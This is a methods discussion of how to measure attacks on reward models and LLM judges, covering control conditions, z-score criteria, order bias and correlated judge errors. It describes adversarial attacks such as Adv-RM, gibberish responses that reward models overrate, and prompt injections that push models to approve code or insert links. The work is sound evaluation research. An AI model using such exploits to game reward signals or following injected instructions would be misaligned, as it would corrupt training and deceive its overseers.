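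Researchers can also discard pairs that they cannot tell apart. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for training data. When the legal context contained an answer, it compared responses first on whether they attempted one, then on faithfulness to the source, correctness and completeness, and stopped at the first difference. When the context contained no answer, it compared them only on whether they abstained. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference. The other 2,380 were ties, so these rules would have given no basis for a ground truth label that named a winner.

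Discarding ties changes the denominator of the attack success rate. Suppose an attack produces 100 pairs, of which 60 are ties, 30 are reversals and 10 are correctly ranked. The success rate is 30 percent of all attempts if ties count as failures, and 75 percent of the pairs with a clear difference in quality if ties are discarded. For attacks that make small edits, discarding pairs with similar text would remove most of the output, including edits that exposed a real flaw.

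### Running the procedure without the attack

The remedies above reduce chance reversals but do not measure how many remain. For that, researchers need a control condition, in which they follow the same procedure without the attack and count how often the results still meet the criterion.

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, used two such controls. They attacked two small automatic judges by appending text to one of two answers, and counted how often the verdict changed in favour of that answer. For one control they appended random text of the same length, and for the other, the tokens of successful attacks in shuffled order.

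| Appended text | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Shuffled attack tokens | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Handwritten request to choose the answer | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimized to change the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The random-text control rules out the explanation that any extra text disturbs the judge. The shuffled tokens test whether the words are enough without their order, and evidently the order accounts for most of the effect. The handwritten request succeeds about 5 percent of the time, only about 4 points more than the random control.

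These control rates are far below the 50 percent that the model gives for equally good responses. Maloyan and colleagues counted changes from an earlier verdict, so an answer that had lost by a wide margin would need a large disturbance to win. A control rate therefore applies only to the set of pairs and the counting rule used to measure it.

Zhang and colleagues tested random tokens, which serve as a control for attacks on reward models. Under the Llama-based model, the random tokens had a success rate of zero, while all 800 responses from one gibberish attack outscored their GPT-5 references. Subtracting the control rate therefore leaves the attack's success rate unchanged, and scoring noise could not plausibly explain the gap.

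Shi and colleagues measured the baseline attack success rate, which is how often the judge chooses the attacker's response before the attacker adds any text. On one question, the baseline was 1 percent, and their attack raised the rate to 97 percent. On another, Mistral-7B had a baseline of 50 percent, which the researchers note made success easier for every method. An attack on that question could add at most 50 points. On LLMBar, Mistral-7B chose the right response 85.7 percent of the time without an attack, so it could already have been choosing the wrong one in up to 14.3 percent of trials. This makes the handwritten sentence's 18.8 percent on that benchmark less impressive.

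*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a "No attack" condition in a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model is asked to process. The attacks target language models, but the same logic applies to a control for reward models. In the email task, the attacker wants the summary to include a particular link, which GPT-4o never did without an attack. In the code review task, the attacker wants the model to approve a change, and GPT-4o approved 27 percent of the changes without an attack. A control matters more when an ordinary output can easily meet the criterion for success than when the criterion requires something bizarre. A preference reversal is more like the code approval, since the ground truth is a choice between only two responses.

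Newer models also have a baseline success rate above zero. Averaged over the benchmark's four tasks, the rate without an attack was 8 percent on GPT-5.6 and 10 percent on Qwen3.5-9B. With the strongest handwritten attack, it was 61 percent on GPT-5.6 and 98 percent on Qwen3.5-9B.

### Subtracting the control rate

For GPT-4o in the code review task, the simplest attack only appended an instruction, while the strongest pretended to come from a senior engineer. The simplest had a success rate of 27 percent and the strongest 89 percent. If a is the rate under attack and c the control rate, there are two ways to correct for c:

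increase over control = a − c

share of remaining cases = (a − c) / (1 − c)

GPT-4o approved 27 percent of changes both in the control and under the simplest attack, so that rate is no evidence that the attack worked. The strongest attack raised approval to 89 percent, a gain of 62 points. Dividing this gain by the 73 percent of changes that GPT-4o did not approve in the control gives 85 percent, a calculation with the same form as chance-corrected measures of agreement between annotators. If the attack never turns an approval into a refusal, the 85 percent estimates how often it works when the model would otherwise have refused approval.

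Subtracting the control rate adds its sampling error to the result. Each rate comes from 100 documents. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, the 95 percent interval around the 62-point difference is about 11 points either way. For GPT-4.1, the simplest attack raised the rate from 27 to 30 percent, and the interval around that 3-point increase is about 12 points either way, which includes zero. Counting the individual documents whose outcome changed would give a more precise answer.

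The two corrections can lead to different conclusions. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that adds cautionary instructions to the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the code review task, the attack succeeded 94 percent of the time without the defence and 93 percent with it. The control rate was 13 percent without the defence and 29 percent with it. By subtraction, the attack's effect fell from 81 points to 64 with the defence, but mainly because the model approved more changes when there was no attack. The second correction gives 93 percent without the defence and 90 percent with it, which describes the defence's lack of effect much better. Publishing both raw rates lets readers see why the corrections differ.

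A control for an attack on a reward model must also include any selection that the attack performs. Suppose an attack edits one response for each of 100 prompts and always produces a version that the target prefers to the original. The ground truth prefers the original in 45 of the pairs. As a control, researchers make 200 random edits of the same size. The target prefers the edited version in 100 of these pairs, and the ground truth prefers the original in 33 of those 100. Dividing by all 200 edits gives a control rate of 16.5 percent and an apparent gain of 28.5 points. But the attack produces only edits that the target prefers, so the right control rate is 33 percent and the gain is 12 points. If the attack also tries many edits for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest target score, the control must try the same number and select in the same way.

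## How are scores compared with a baseline distribution?

To guard against chance reversals, Bukharin and colleagues added a strict criterion to their simulated experiments. It compares the attacking response with the range of ordinary responses to the same prompt instead of with a single response. The attack succeeds if the target scores its response above the baseline average and the gold model scores it far below. For an attacking response y:

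z_target(y) > 0 and z_gold(y) < −1.96

z(y) = (score of y − mean baseline score) / standard deviation of the baseline scores

Each scorer has its own mean and standard deviation. Adding a constant to all of a scorer's scores for a prompt, or doubling them, doesn't change the z-scores. This makes z-scores comparable between scorers even when their raw scores can't be compared directly.

### A worked example

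Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Researchers sample eight responses from the baseline policy and score them with the target and gold models. The target's scores are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The gold model's scores are −16, −14, −12, −10, −10, −8, −6 and −4, with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 4. The table shows the results for four invented attacks. For the standard criterion, each is paired with a baseline response that has average scores, 5 from the target and −10 from the gold model.

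| Attacking response | Target score (z) | Gold score (z) | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice under too many headings | 9 (+2.0) | −13 (−0.75) | Success | Failure |
| Advice interrupted by gibberish | 6 (+0.5) | −22 (−3.0) | Success | Success |
| Advice without punctuation | 8 (+1.5) | −17 (−1.75) | Success | Failure |
| The question repeated ten times | 4 (−0.5) | −26 (−4.0) | Failure | Failure |

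The response with too many headings has the highest target score, but its gold-model score is only slightly below average. The repeated question is the worst response, and the target model does not give it a high score.

The strict criterion does not involve a second response, so an attack can meet it and still fail the standard one. If the researchers had paired the gibberish with the baseline response that the target scores at 7, there would have been no reversal.

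The condition on the target is lenient, since about half of all ordinary responses meet it, but it is relevant to training. Algorithms such as GRPO make a response more likely when it scores above the average of the responses sampled with it. If training starts from the baseline policy, it would therefore initially encourage a response with a positive z-score.

### The cutoff and the chance rate

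Bukharin and colleagues describe the second condition as a gold score in the bottom 5 percent of the baseline scores, but their formula uses a cutoff of −1.96. In a normal distribution, only 2.5 percent of scores are below −1.96, and the 5 percent figure also counts the unusually good scores above +1.96. The cutoff for the bottom 5 percent is −1.645, so the response without punctuation, which scored −1.75, would succeed by the paper's description but fail by its formula.

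If the two scorers were independent and both sets of scores were normally distributed, an ordinary response would meet the strict criterion by chance 1.25 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.025). Among responses that score above average with the target, the rate would be 2.5 percent. For the standard criterion, the rates would be 25 and 50 percent, respectively.

Accidental successes are rarer when the scorers partly agree. Their rate falls from 1.25 to 0.23 percent when the correlation between scores is 0.5, and to about 0.004 percent when it is 0.8.

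### Results of the simulated experiment

Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. They used it to relabel HelpSteer2-Preference, a public preference dataset, and trained smaller reward models on the new labels. They then attacked one of these models and calculated success rates over 128 prompts.

| Method | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
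|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.31% | 92.91% | 100% | 100% |
| Over-optimised policy | 8.31% | 2.85% | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| TextFooler | 9.57% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the test prompts, TextFooler seems more than twice as successful as the over-optimised policy by the standard criterion, but it has no successes by the strict one. Swapping synonyms in an ordinary response rarely lowers the gold score by two standard deviations. TextFooler's 0 percent success rate therefore means that it did not produce terrible responses that the target liked, but the target may still have misjudged many of the small changes.

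The over-optimised policy's rate of 1.34 percent, with a standard error of 1.02 points, is no evidence of an exploit. If the target and the gold model scored independently, the rate would be 1.25 percent by chance, or up to 2.5 percent for a policy trained to score above average with the target. The two models are not really independent, so the true chance rate is probably lower, but 128 prompts are too few to detect the difference.

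The paper gives a standard error of zero for the rates of 0 and 100 percent, because the usual formula returns zero whenever all outcomes are the same. But if an attack succeeds on none of 128 prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, and if it succeeds on all 128, the true rate could be as low as about 97.7 percent. Even with this uncertainty, chance cannot explain Adv-RM's result.

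### Training an attack on the grading rule

Adv-RM has an advantage over the other methods because its training reward includes half of the strict criterion. The threshold T(x) is the baseline average, so a response that passes it has a positive target z-score. The filter applied after training checks this again.

When Bukharin and colleagues removed the threshold, the strict success rate fell from 92.91 percent to zero, presumably because the attacking policy then wrote responses that both reward models scored badly. The strict success rate was 73.27 percent without the filter and 16.41 percent when the two reward models had equal weight in the training reward.

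The other half of the criterion is a fairer test, since the gold model's scores were not part of the attack's training reward. But the second reward model was trained on the gold model's labels and differed from the target only in the random seed that set the order of its training data. A policy rewarded for low scores from the second model is therefore likely to get low gold scores too. TextFooler and the over-optimised policy did not have this advantage, because they only had to raise the target's score.

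The 100 percent success rate shows that Adv-RM reliably produces poor responses that the target scores above average, as its designers intended. It does not show how much the target overrates them, because a z-score of 0.01 counts the same as a z-score of 5. Reporting success rates at several thresholds for the target's z-score, such as 0, 1 and 2, would show this, and would include thresholds that the attack was not trained to pass.

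### A weak or a strong baseline policy

A stronger baseline policy makes the condition on the target harder to meet, because its responses usually have higher target scores. The condition on the gold score becomes easier to meet, because more responses are far below a high average. The next table shows grades for the four attacks on the wine question against two more invented baselines. For the weak policy, the target's mean is 3 and the gold mean is −18, with the same standard deviations as before. For the strong policy, the target's mean is 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the gold mean is −4 with a standard deviation of 2.

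| Attacking response | Weak baseline | Original baseline | Strong baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice under too many headings | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Advice interrupted by gibberish | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Advice without punctuation | Failure | Failure | Success |
| The question repeated ten times | Success | Failure | Failure |

No attack succeeds against more than one baseline. Against the strong policy's baseline, sound advice with too many headings counts as a terrible response because the policy's ordinary responses are so good.

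Ranking language models involves a similar problem. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards on which an automatic judge compares every model with one reference model. They tried 22 models as the reference on a benchmark of 750 queries, and checked each resulting ranking against one based on comparisons between all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, with a Kendall's tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest of the 22, with 0.818. On about 500 queries, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. Likewise, losing to a very strong model is poor evidence that an attacking response is bad.

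When an attack is meant to predict what will go wrong in training, the natural baseline is the model that training would start from. Bukharin and colleagues chose this kind of baseline. Their attacking policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the z-scores they published for individual examples use that model's average score for the prompt. Success rates measured against different baselines should not be compared.

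### Separate distributions for each prompt, or one for all

Researchers can also pool the baseline scores for all prompts and calculate one mean and one standard deviation. Tamber and colleagues did this before training language models with different reward models. They ran the initial model on all the training prompts and used the pooled mean and standard deviation to put the rewards on a common scale, so they could compare the training runs.

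Pooling is suitable for that purpose but not for grading a single response, because every score depends partly on the prompt. Suppose the target's pooled mean is 5 and the pooled standard deviation is 4, but on one prompt the ordinary responses average 13 with a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores 9 is two standard deviations below average for its prompt, yet its pooled z-score is +1. The gold score has the same problem, since ordinary responses to a prompt with low gold scores overall could have pooled z-scores below −1.96.

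Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt has a drawback too. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the baseline responses may be almost identical, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 in their gold scores. A trivial flaw that lowers the score by half a point then gives a z-score of −2.5.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much optimization improves the gold score with a compromise, subtracting each prompt's mean but dividing by one fixed standard deviation. For grading attacks, this removes differences in average score between prompts without magnifying small flaws where the baseline responses are nearly identical. It also ignores real differences in spread, so the cutoff is harder to reach on prompts where ordinary responses vary little.

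### Too few baseline responses

The z-score formula treats the baseline mean and standard deviation as known, although researchers estimate them from a sample. Psychologists have the same difficulty when they compare one patient with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person for whom words and sounds have tastes, warns that z-scores exaggerate how abnormal a case is when there are fewer than 50 controls. It uses a modified t-test instead, which for n baseline responses is:

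t = (score − mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/n)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Here s is the sample standard deviation. If the scores are normal, the formula also gives the probability that an ordinary response has an unmodified z-score below −1.96.

| Baseline responses | Ordinary responses with z below −1.96 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 8 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 2.9% |
| Unlimited | 2.5% |

With eight responses, a cutoff of −1.96 marks roughly the bottom 5 percent. Restoring 2.5 percent would require a cutoff of −2.51, and the gibberish in the first example, at −3.0, still falls below that. The condition on the target is unaffected if the target's scores are symmetric, because a new response is equally likely to score above or below the sample mean.

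Extra baseline responses are cheap when a reward model does the scoring. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 for each of their 128 evaluation prompts.

### Skewed scores

More samples do not help if the scores are not normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four of their prompts, from a reward model closely related to the one in the Adv-RM experiment. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75 (a symmetric distribution has 0). For a gamma-shaped distribution with skewness −0.75, about 4 percent of ordinary responses would have a z-score below −1.96, compared with 2.5 percent for a normal distribution.

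The shape of the score distribution varies with the reward model and the policy. *AdaBoN* (2025), which proposes a way to divide a sampling budget among prompts, found that the distributions were mostly smooth but sometimes skewed. The reward model ArmoRM's scores for one Qwen model's responses had a long lower tail on the vast majority of prompts, while two other reward models gave much less skewed scores for the same policy.

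Scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama-based model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, can also be irregularly distributed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plotted the model's scores in nine cases from competition mathematics. The top 20 percent of scores fitted a normal curve in every case, but the rest were skewed or had several peaks. The strict criterion's cutoff is in the lower tail, so a normal fit in the upper tail is of little use for it.

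*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) consistently found two peaks in the scores for individual prompts with all three reward models it used. It suggests that Bradley-Terry training may cause this by separating preferred responses from rejected ones. When there are two peaks, the cutoff depends heavily on how often the baseline policy fails. Suppose good answers have gold scores around +5 and wrong answers around −5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If half the baseline answers are wrong, the cutoff is about −10, and a typical wrong answer has a z-score of only −0.98. If 5 percent are wrong, the cutoff is about −0.2, and the same wrong answer has a z-score of −3.96.

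Some reward scores are closer to a normal distribution. In *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling, the pooled scores from a Nemotron reward model roughly followed one normal curve for correct responses and another for incorrect ones. But some scores were unusually low, and even one such score can distort a small baseline. If the lowest gold score in the wine example were −40 instead of −16, the standard deviation would rise from 4 to 11.4. The gibberish would then have a z-score of −0.8, and the attack would be judged a failure.

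The modified t-test does not correct for skewed scores. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2006) reports simulations with control groups whose scores were skewed or heavy-tailed. Tests meant to have a 5 percent error rate had rates of up to 14.31 percent with z-scores and 9.96 percent with the modified t-test.

Comparing ranks doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. Among 39 baseline responses and one other ordinary response, each of the 40 is equally likely to have the lowest gold score, whatever the distribution. A test that requires the attacking response to score below all 39 would therefore be met by an ordinary response exactly 2.5 percent of the time, apart from ties. But a rank doesn't show how far apart the scores are, so a response slightly worse than the worst baseline response counts the same as gibberish. Publishing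 the z-score alongside the rank would show the difference.

### People and automatic judges

Bukharin and colleagues used only the standard criterion when people or automatic judges provided the ground truth. Both gave verdicts on pairs instead of scores, so there was no mean or standard deviation from which to calculate a z-score.

Some automatic judges give ratings, but the cutoff may fall outside a short scale. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a study of attacks on automatic judges, had one judge rate 100 rejected responses from 1 to 5 without an attack. The average was 2.68, and 37.7 percent of the responses received a 4 or 5. These ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a z-score of −1.96 corresponds to a rating of roughly −0.06. Since the lowest possible rating is 1, no response could meet the strict criterion against this baseline. A response could meet it if the baseline ratings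 were consistently high.

Comparing each attack with several baseline responses could partly replace the strict criterion. If the judge is consistent, an ordinary response has a 1/5 chance of losing to all of four baseline responses, a 1/10 chance with nine, and a 1/40 chance with 39. The last figure matches the strict cutoff but requires many more judgments. Annotators in the Adv-RM study judged 50 pairs for each method, and with 39 comparisons per attack they would have to judge 1,950.

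The judge's mistakes would also matter more. Even if a terrible response had a 90 percent chance of losing each comparison, it would lose all 39 only 1.6 percent of the time, so the rule would have to allow a few wins. More comparisons do not correct a consistent bias, because a judge biased against short answers will mark a short answer down against every baseline response.

A more practical test would compare the attack with a few baseline responses and measure how much worse it is. Judges in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues could call a win or a loss slight or clear. If an attack counted as successful only when it lost clearly to each of four ordinary responses, slight preferences would no longer count, and the verdict would not depend on one lucky or unlucky choice of y2. How often an ordinary response would also lose clearly to all four is unknown in advance, but researchers could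 measure this by submitting ordinary responses to the same test.

### A GPT-5 answer as the reference

Zhang and colleagues compare each response from their gibberish attacks, called TOMPA, with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt rather than with a baseline distribution. An attack succeeds if the target reward model scores its response higher than GPT-5's. The table shows results for two versions of the attack, with random tokens as a control.

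| Text scored by the Llama-based model | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, first version | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, second version | +43.78 | 100% |

This criterion is harder for the target to meet than the strict one, because GPT-5's answers are presumably better than a small baseline model's. It has no explicit condition on true quality, and none is needed for gibberish. A GPT-5 answer would be a poor reference for readable responses, because many acceptable answers are worse.

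The random tokens are useful as a control but could not serve as a baseline distribution, because almost any sensible response would have a z-score above 30 against them, including an average GPT-5 answer. Their standard deviation within a prompt is about 0.64, estimated from the average highest and lowest scores among the eight sequences per prompt (−2.33 and −4.16).

A second control is the attacking model's output before training. In the second version of the attack, this output scored −18.15 on average and beat the GPT-5 answers 1.125 percent of the time. It is a closer comparison than random tokens because the same model produced it by the same procedure, without the training.

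When each prompt has only one reference answer, a reference with an unusually low score can inflate the success rate. Under the Qwen-based model, random tokens had a success rate of 1 percent, even though they averaged −7.94 and the GPT-5 answers averaged +8.12. That is eight of 800 sequences, and eight were sampled for each prompt, so a single low-scoring GPT-5 answer could account for all of them. Using the average score of several GPT-5 answers as the reference would make this less likely.

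## Who should decide which response is really better?

Researchers have used five kinds of sources to judge response quality. These differ in cost, independence from the target reward model, and the mistakes they make.

| Source of ground truth | Cost | Independence from the target | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model | Very low | Low if the two learned from similar data | Overrates some of the same poor responses as the target |
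| Automatic judge | Low, with two calls per pair to try both orders | Varies, and hard to know in advance | Favours a position, misses a flaw or punishes unusual wording |
| Human annotators | High | High | Small samples, overlooked flaws, inconsistent choices between close responses |
| Rule-based check of a known answer | Almost none | Nearly complete | Ignores everything except the answer it checks |
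| Label fixed by construction | Almost none | Depends on how researchers make the response | The finished response does not deserve its label |

A rule-based check is usually the best choice where one exists, because comparing two numbers, for example, involves no learned preference that a reward model could share. But such checks cover very little, and a program that looks for the word "Paris" would pass the answer from Yang and colleagues that places Paris in Asia. Bukharin and colleagues note that an earlier project on adversarial training was limited to tasks with rule-based checks, like the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset.

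The researchers later attacked Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the gold model from their own simulations, and people confirmed the attack's success in 83 percent of the pairs. This does not affect the simulated results, where the gold model defines quality, but the model can evidently be a very poor substitute for human judgment on responses written to fool it.

### The same attacks under three judges

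That later experiment targeted three of the top reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard: a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, the former gold model (Llama-Nemotron 70B for short) and the larger Nemotron 340B. Adv-RM found a different weakness in each. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B gave them to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B gave them to responses without punctuation.

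Bukharin and colleagues applied the standard criterion with three sources of ground truth. Four human annotators, working blind, judged 50 samples for each method and could call two responses similar in quality. Two automatic judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, ranked the responses for 128 prompts, and a preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped.

| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
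|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| | Over-optimised policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| | Over-optimised policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| | Over-optimised policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

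Adv-RM has a higher success rate than the older attacks on every target under every judge, but most other conclusions depend on the judge. On the Skywork model, TextFooler and the over-optimised policy were equally successful according to people, but TextFooler was well ahead according to R1 and well behind according to Llama 405B. A developer choosing a reward model that resists Adv-RM would also get conflicting results. By Llama 405B's verdicts, Llama-Nemotron 70B is far more robust than Nemotron 340B (Adv-RM success rates of 24 and 82 percent), but people found no clear difference between them (83 and 79 percent).

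The human figures are less precise, with standard errors mostly between 5 and 6 points, compared with at most 4.4 for the automatic judges. More human verdicts would have been expensive, since three attacks on three targets already come to about 450 pairs. The same design takes 2,304 calls to each automatic judge, which is little work for a computer. The published protocol doesn't include how often the four annotators agreed, so readers can't tell how many of the human verdicts were close calls.

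### How order and ties change the count

The published standard errors for the automatic judges fit a denominator of 128. Pairs on which a judge changed its preference with the order therefore stayed in the total and counted as failures. Other rules are possible, and they can give very different rates. Suppose an automatic judge may also answer "equal", and sees 100 pairs in both orders with these results:

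- It prefers the ordinary response both times in 40 pairs.
- It prefers the ordinary response once and answers "equal" once in 10 pairs.
- It prefers whichever response comes first in 30 pairs.
- It answers "equal" both times in 10 pairs.
- It prefers the attacking response both times in 10 pairs.

| Rule | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Show each pair once, in a random order | 60% on average |
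| Require the same preference in both orders | 40% |
| Average the two verdicts | 50% |
| Require the same preference and discard all other pairs | 80% |

LLM judges often change their preferences. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, adjusted to similar lengths. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the choice in 24 percent of pairs for the most consistent combination of judge and prompt layout, and in 53 percent for the least consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25 percent of answer pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76 percent with Llama3-8B-Instruct.

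The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In seven of the eight combinations that Zarei and colleagues tested, the judge favoured the position next to the article. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the second summary when the article came last, and overwhelmingly favoured the first when the article came first. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's position bias with one prompt and subtract it from results obtained with another.

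Requiring a judge to choose the same response in both orders mostly removes verdicts that are no better than guesses. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small language models as judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Swapping the order changed the choice in 32 to 50 percent of the pairs. On those pairs, the original verdict was right 47 to 51 percent of the time. On the pairs where the choice stayed the same, it was right 60 to 69 percent of the time, so requiring agreement still leaves many wrong verdicts. JudgeBench is difficult and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger judges would probably do better.

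The rule also discards real but slight preferences. Graded verdicts can recover some of these. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a judge's verdict ranges from +2 (the response in the first position is much better) to −2 (the one in the second position is much better). If v₁ is the verdict when the ordinary response comes first and v₂ the verdict after the swap, then:

preference for the ordinary response = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

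bias towards the first position = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

Suppose the judge gives +2 when the ordinary response comes first and +1 when the attacking response does. It preferred the first response both times, so the both-orders rule gives no verdict. The formulas give a preference of 0.5 for the ordinary response and a position bias of 1.5. But a bias this strong makes the preference estimate unreliable, because the scale stops at 2 and the first score might otherwise have been higher.

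An explicit "equal" option lets a judge avoid guessing. Zarei and colleagues combined it with instructions to reflect on each criterion, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. Their measure leaves out pairs that the judge calls equal both times, so some of the improvement may come from guesses that turned into stable ties. Replacing guesses with ties is still useful when evaluating an attack on a reward model, because a tie is not evidence that the attacking response is worse.

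### Did Adv-RM fool the judges too?

Bukharin and colleagues suggest that automatic judges may greatly understate Adv-RM's success, because the attack may fool the judges as well as the target. If so, their success rates for Adv-RM should be lower than the human ones. In four of the six comparisons, the two rates differ by no more than 4 points. R1's rate on Llama-Nemotron 70B is 12 points below the human rate, but the 95 percent interval for that difference is about 13 points either way if the two samples are treated as separate. Only Llama 405B's rate of 24 percent on the same target is clearly too low for sampling error to explain.

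In that case the suggestion is plausible. A judge can easily overlook gibberish in the middle of a long response, whereas a response that only repeats the question is hard to miss, and all three judges caught nearly every one of those. But Llama 405B may instead have been unable to tell which response was better and chosen by position, which also counts as a failure of the attack. To separate the two explanations, the 76 percent it missed would have to be split into pairs where it preferred the attacking response in both orders and pairs where its choice depended on the order, since only the first group would show that it had been fooled.

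The TextFooler results show that automatic judges do not consistently understate success. R1's success rates were 36, 14 and 20 points higher than the human rates on the three targets, and sampling error is unlikely to explain any of these gaps. Ties may explain much of the difference. Many readers would call the original and TextFooler's version similar in quality, which counts as a failed attack. R1 had to rank the two, and a single clumsy synonym could be enough to make it prefer the original both times.

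Read literally, the standard criterion may make R1 the more accurate judge here, since a slightly worse response is still worse. The annotators could choose "similar quality" when the difference was small, so their figures reflect a stricter test and measure how often the edit did noticeable damage. R1 may also have marked responses down for unfamiliar wording rather than lower quality. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour text that is predictable to a language model, and badly chosen synonyms make a response less predictable.

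Llama 405B was given the same task as R1, and its TextFooler rates were only 1 or 2 percent. Random guessing can't explain rates this low, because it would give 25 percent under the both-orders rule. Either Llama consistently preferred the altered text, which seems unlikely for clumsy synonyms, or it chose by position on most pairs. If it chose by position, the low rates would result from the both-orders rule and would be very weak evidence that TextFooler's edits were harmless.

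Human verdicts are the best standard in this experiment, but Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work in which human assessors scored identical summaries inconsistently. People are probably most reliable on obvious flaws, such as Adv-RM's gibberish, and least reliable on single synonym swaps. Their 83 percent figure for Adv-RM on Llama-Nemotron 70B therefore deserves more trust than their 13 percent figure for TextFooler.

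### When the judge shares the target's weaknesses

A judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and useless for confirming an attack. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 poor responses, of which the target overrates 50. A judge also overrates 50 of the 1,000, so it rates 95 percent of them correctly. If its mistakes are independent of the target's, it will overrate two or three of the target's 50 and confirm the other 47 or 48 as successes. If it overrates exactly the same 50, it will confirm none. The attack selects the responses that the target gets wrong, so the judge needs to be accurate on those responses.

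A judge and a target could make the same mistakes because they share training data, a base model or a developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models with the same developer or base architecture. It was also higher when both models were accurate, so although a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, those mistakes are more likely to match a strong target's.

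In the Adv-RM results, Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, which is derived from a Llama model, compared with 99 and 82 percent on the other targets. R1, from another developer, confirmed 71 percent of the same attacks on Llama-Nemotron. Llama 405B's low rate may reflect a weakness common to Llama models. But the attacks on the three targets exploited different flaws, so the gibberish used against Llama-Nemotron may simply have been harder for Llama 405B to detect. Having Llama 405B judge the same kind of gibberish in attacks on an unrelated target would help separate the two explanations.

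Training an attack can also hide weaknesses that reward models share, before any judge sees the responses. In the attacks on the Skywork model and Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM rewarded the attacking policy for responses that a second reward model, Llama-Nemotron 70B, scored low. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to avoid anything that Llama-Nemotron 70B also overrates. Bukharin and colleagues report that attacks do not transfer between the two Nemotron models. For attacks developed on Nemotron 340B, training directly rewarded this result, so it is poor evidence that the two models share no weaknesses. The result in the other direction is more informative, because the attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B used an in-house model as the second reward model.

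Adding a judge from another company helps less than adding an independent one would, because judges tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The judges' errors were correlated across vendors and across the two kinds, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements among the people who supplied the labels, but agreement between two judges still should not count as two independent confirmations.

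### REFORM: a label fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid having someone judge each response by controlling how they produce it. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do this with a method called REFORM, which trains one language model on a dataset's human preferences and another on the same preferences reversed. The first model's responses should belong to the preferred class, and the second model's to the non-preferred class.

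At each step, the language model then proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the procedure uses the target's scores to choose among them, aiming for a low score for a preferred response or a high score for a non-preferred one. The attack succeeds if a new preferred response scores below the dataset's rejected response, or a new non-preferred response scores above the chosen one. With ten or more candidate tokens, the procedure found more overrated responses, but the text was less readable. Optimizing harder against the target also makes it less certain that the text still belongs to its intended class.

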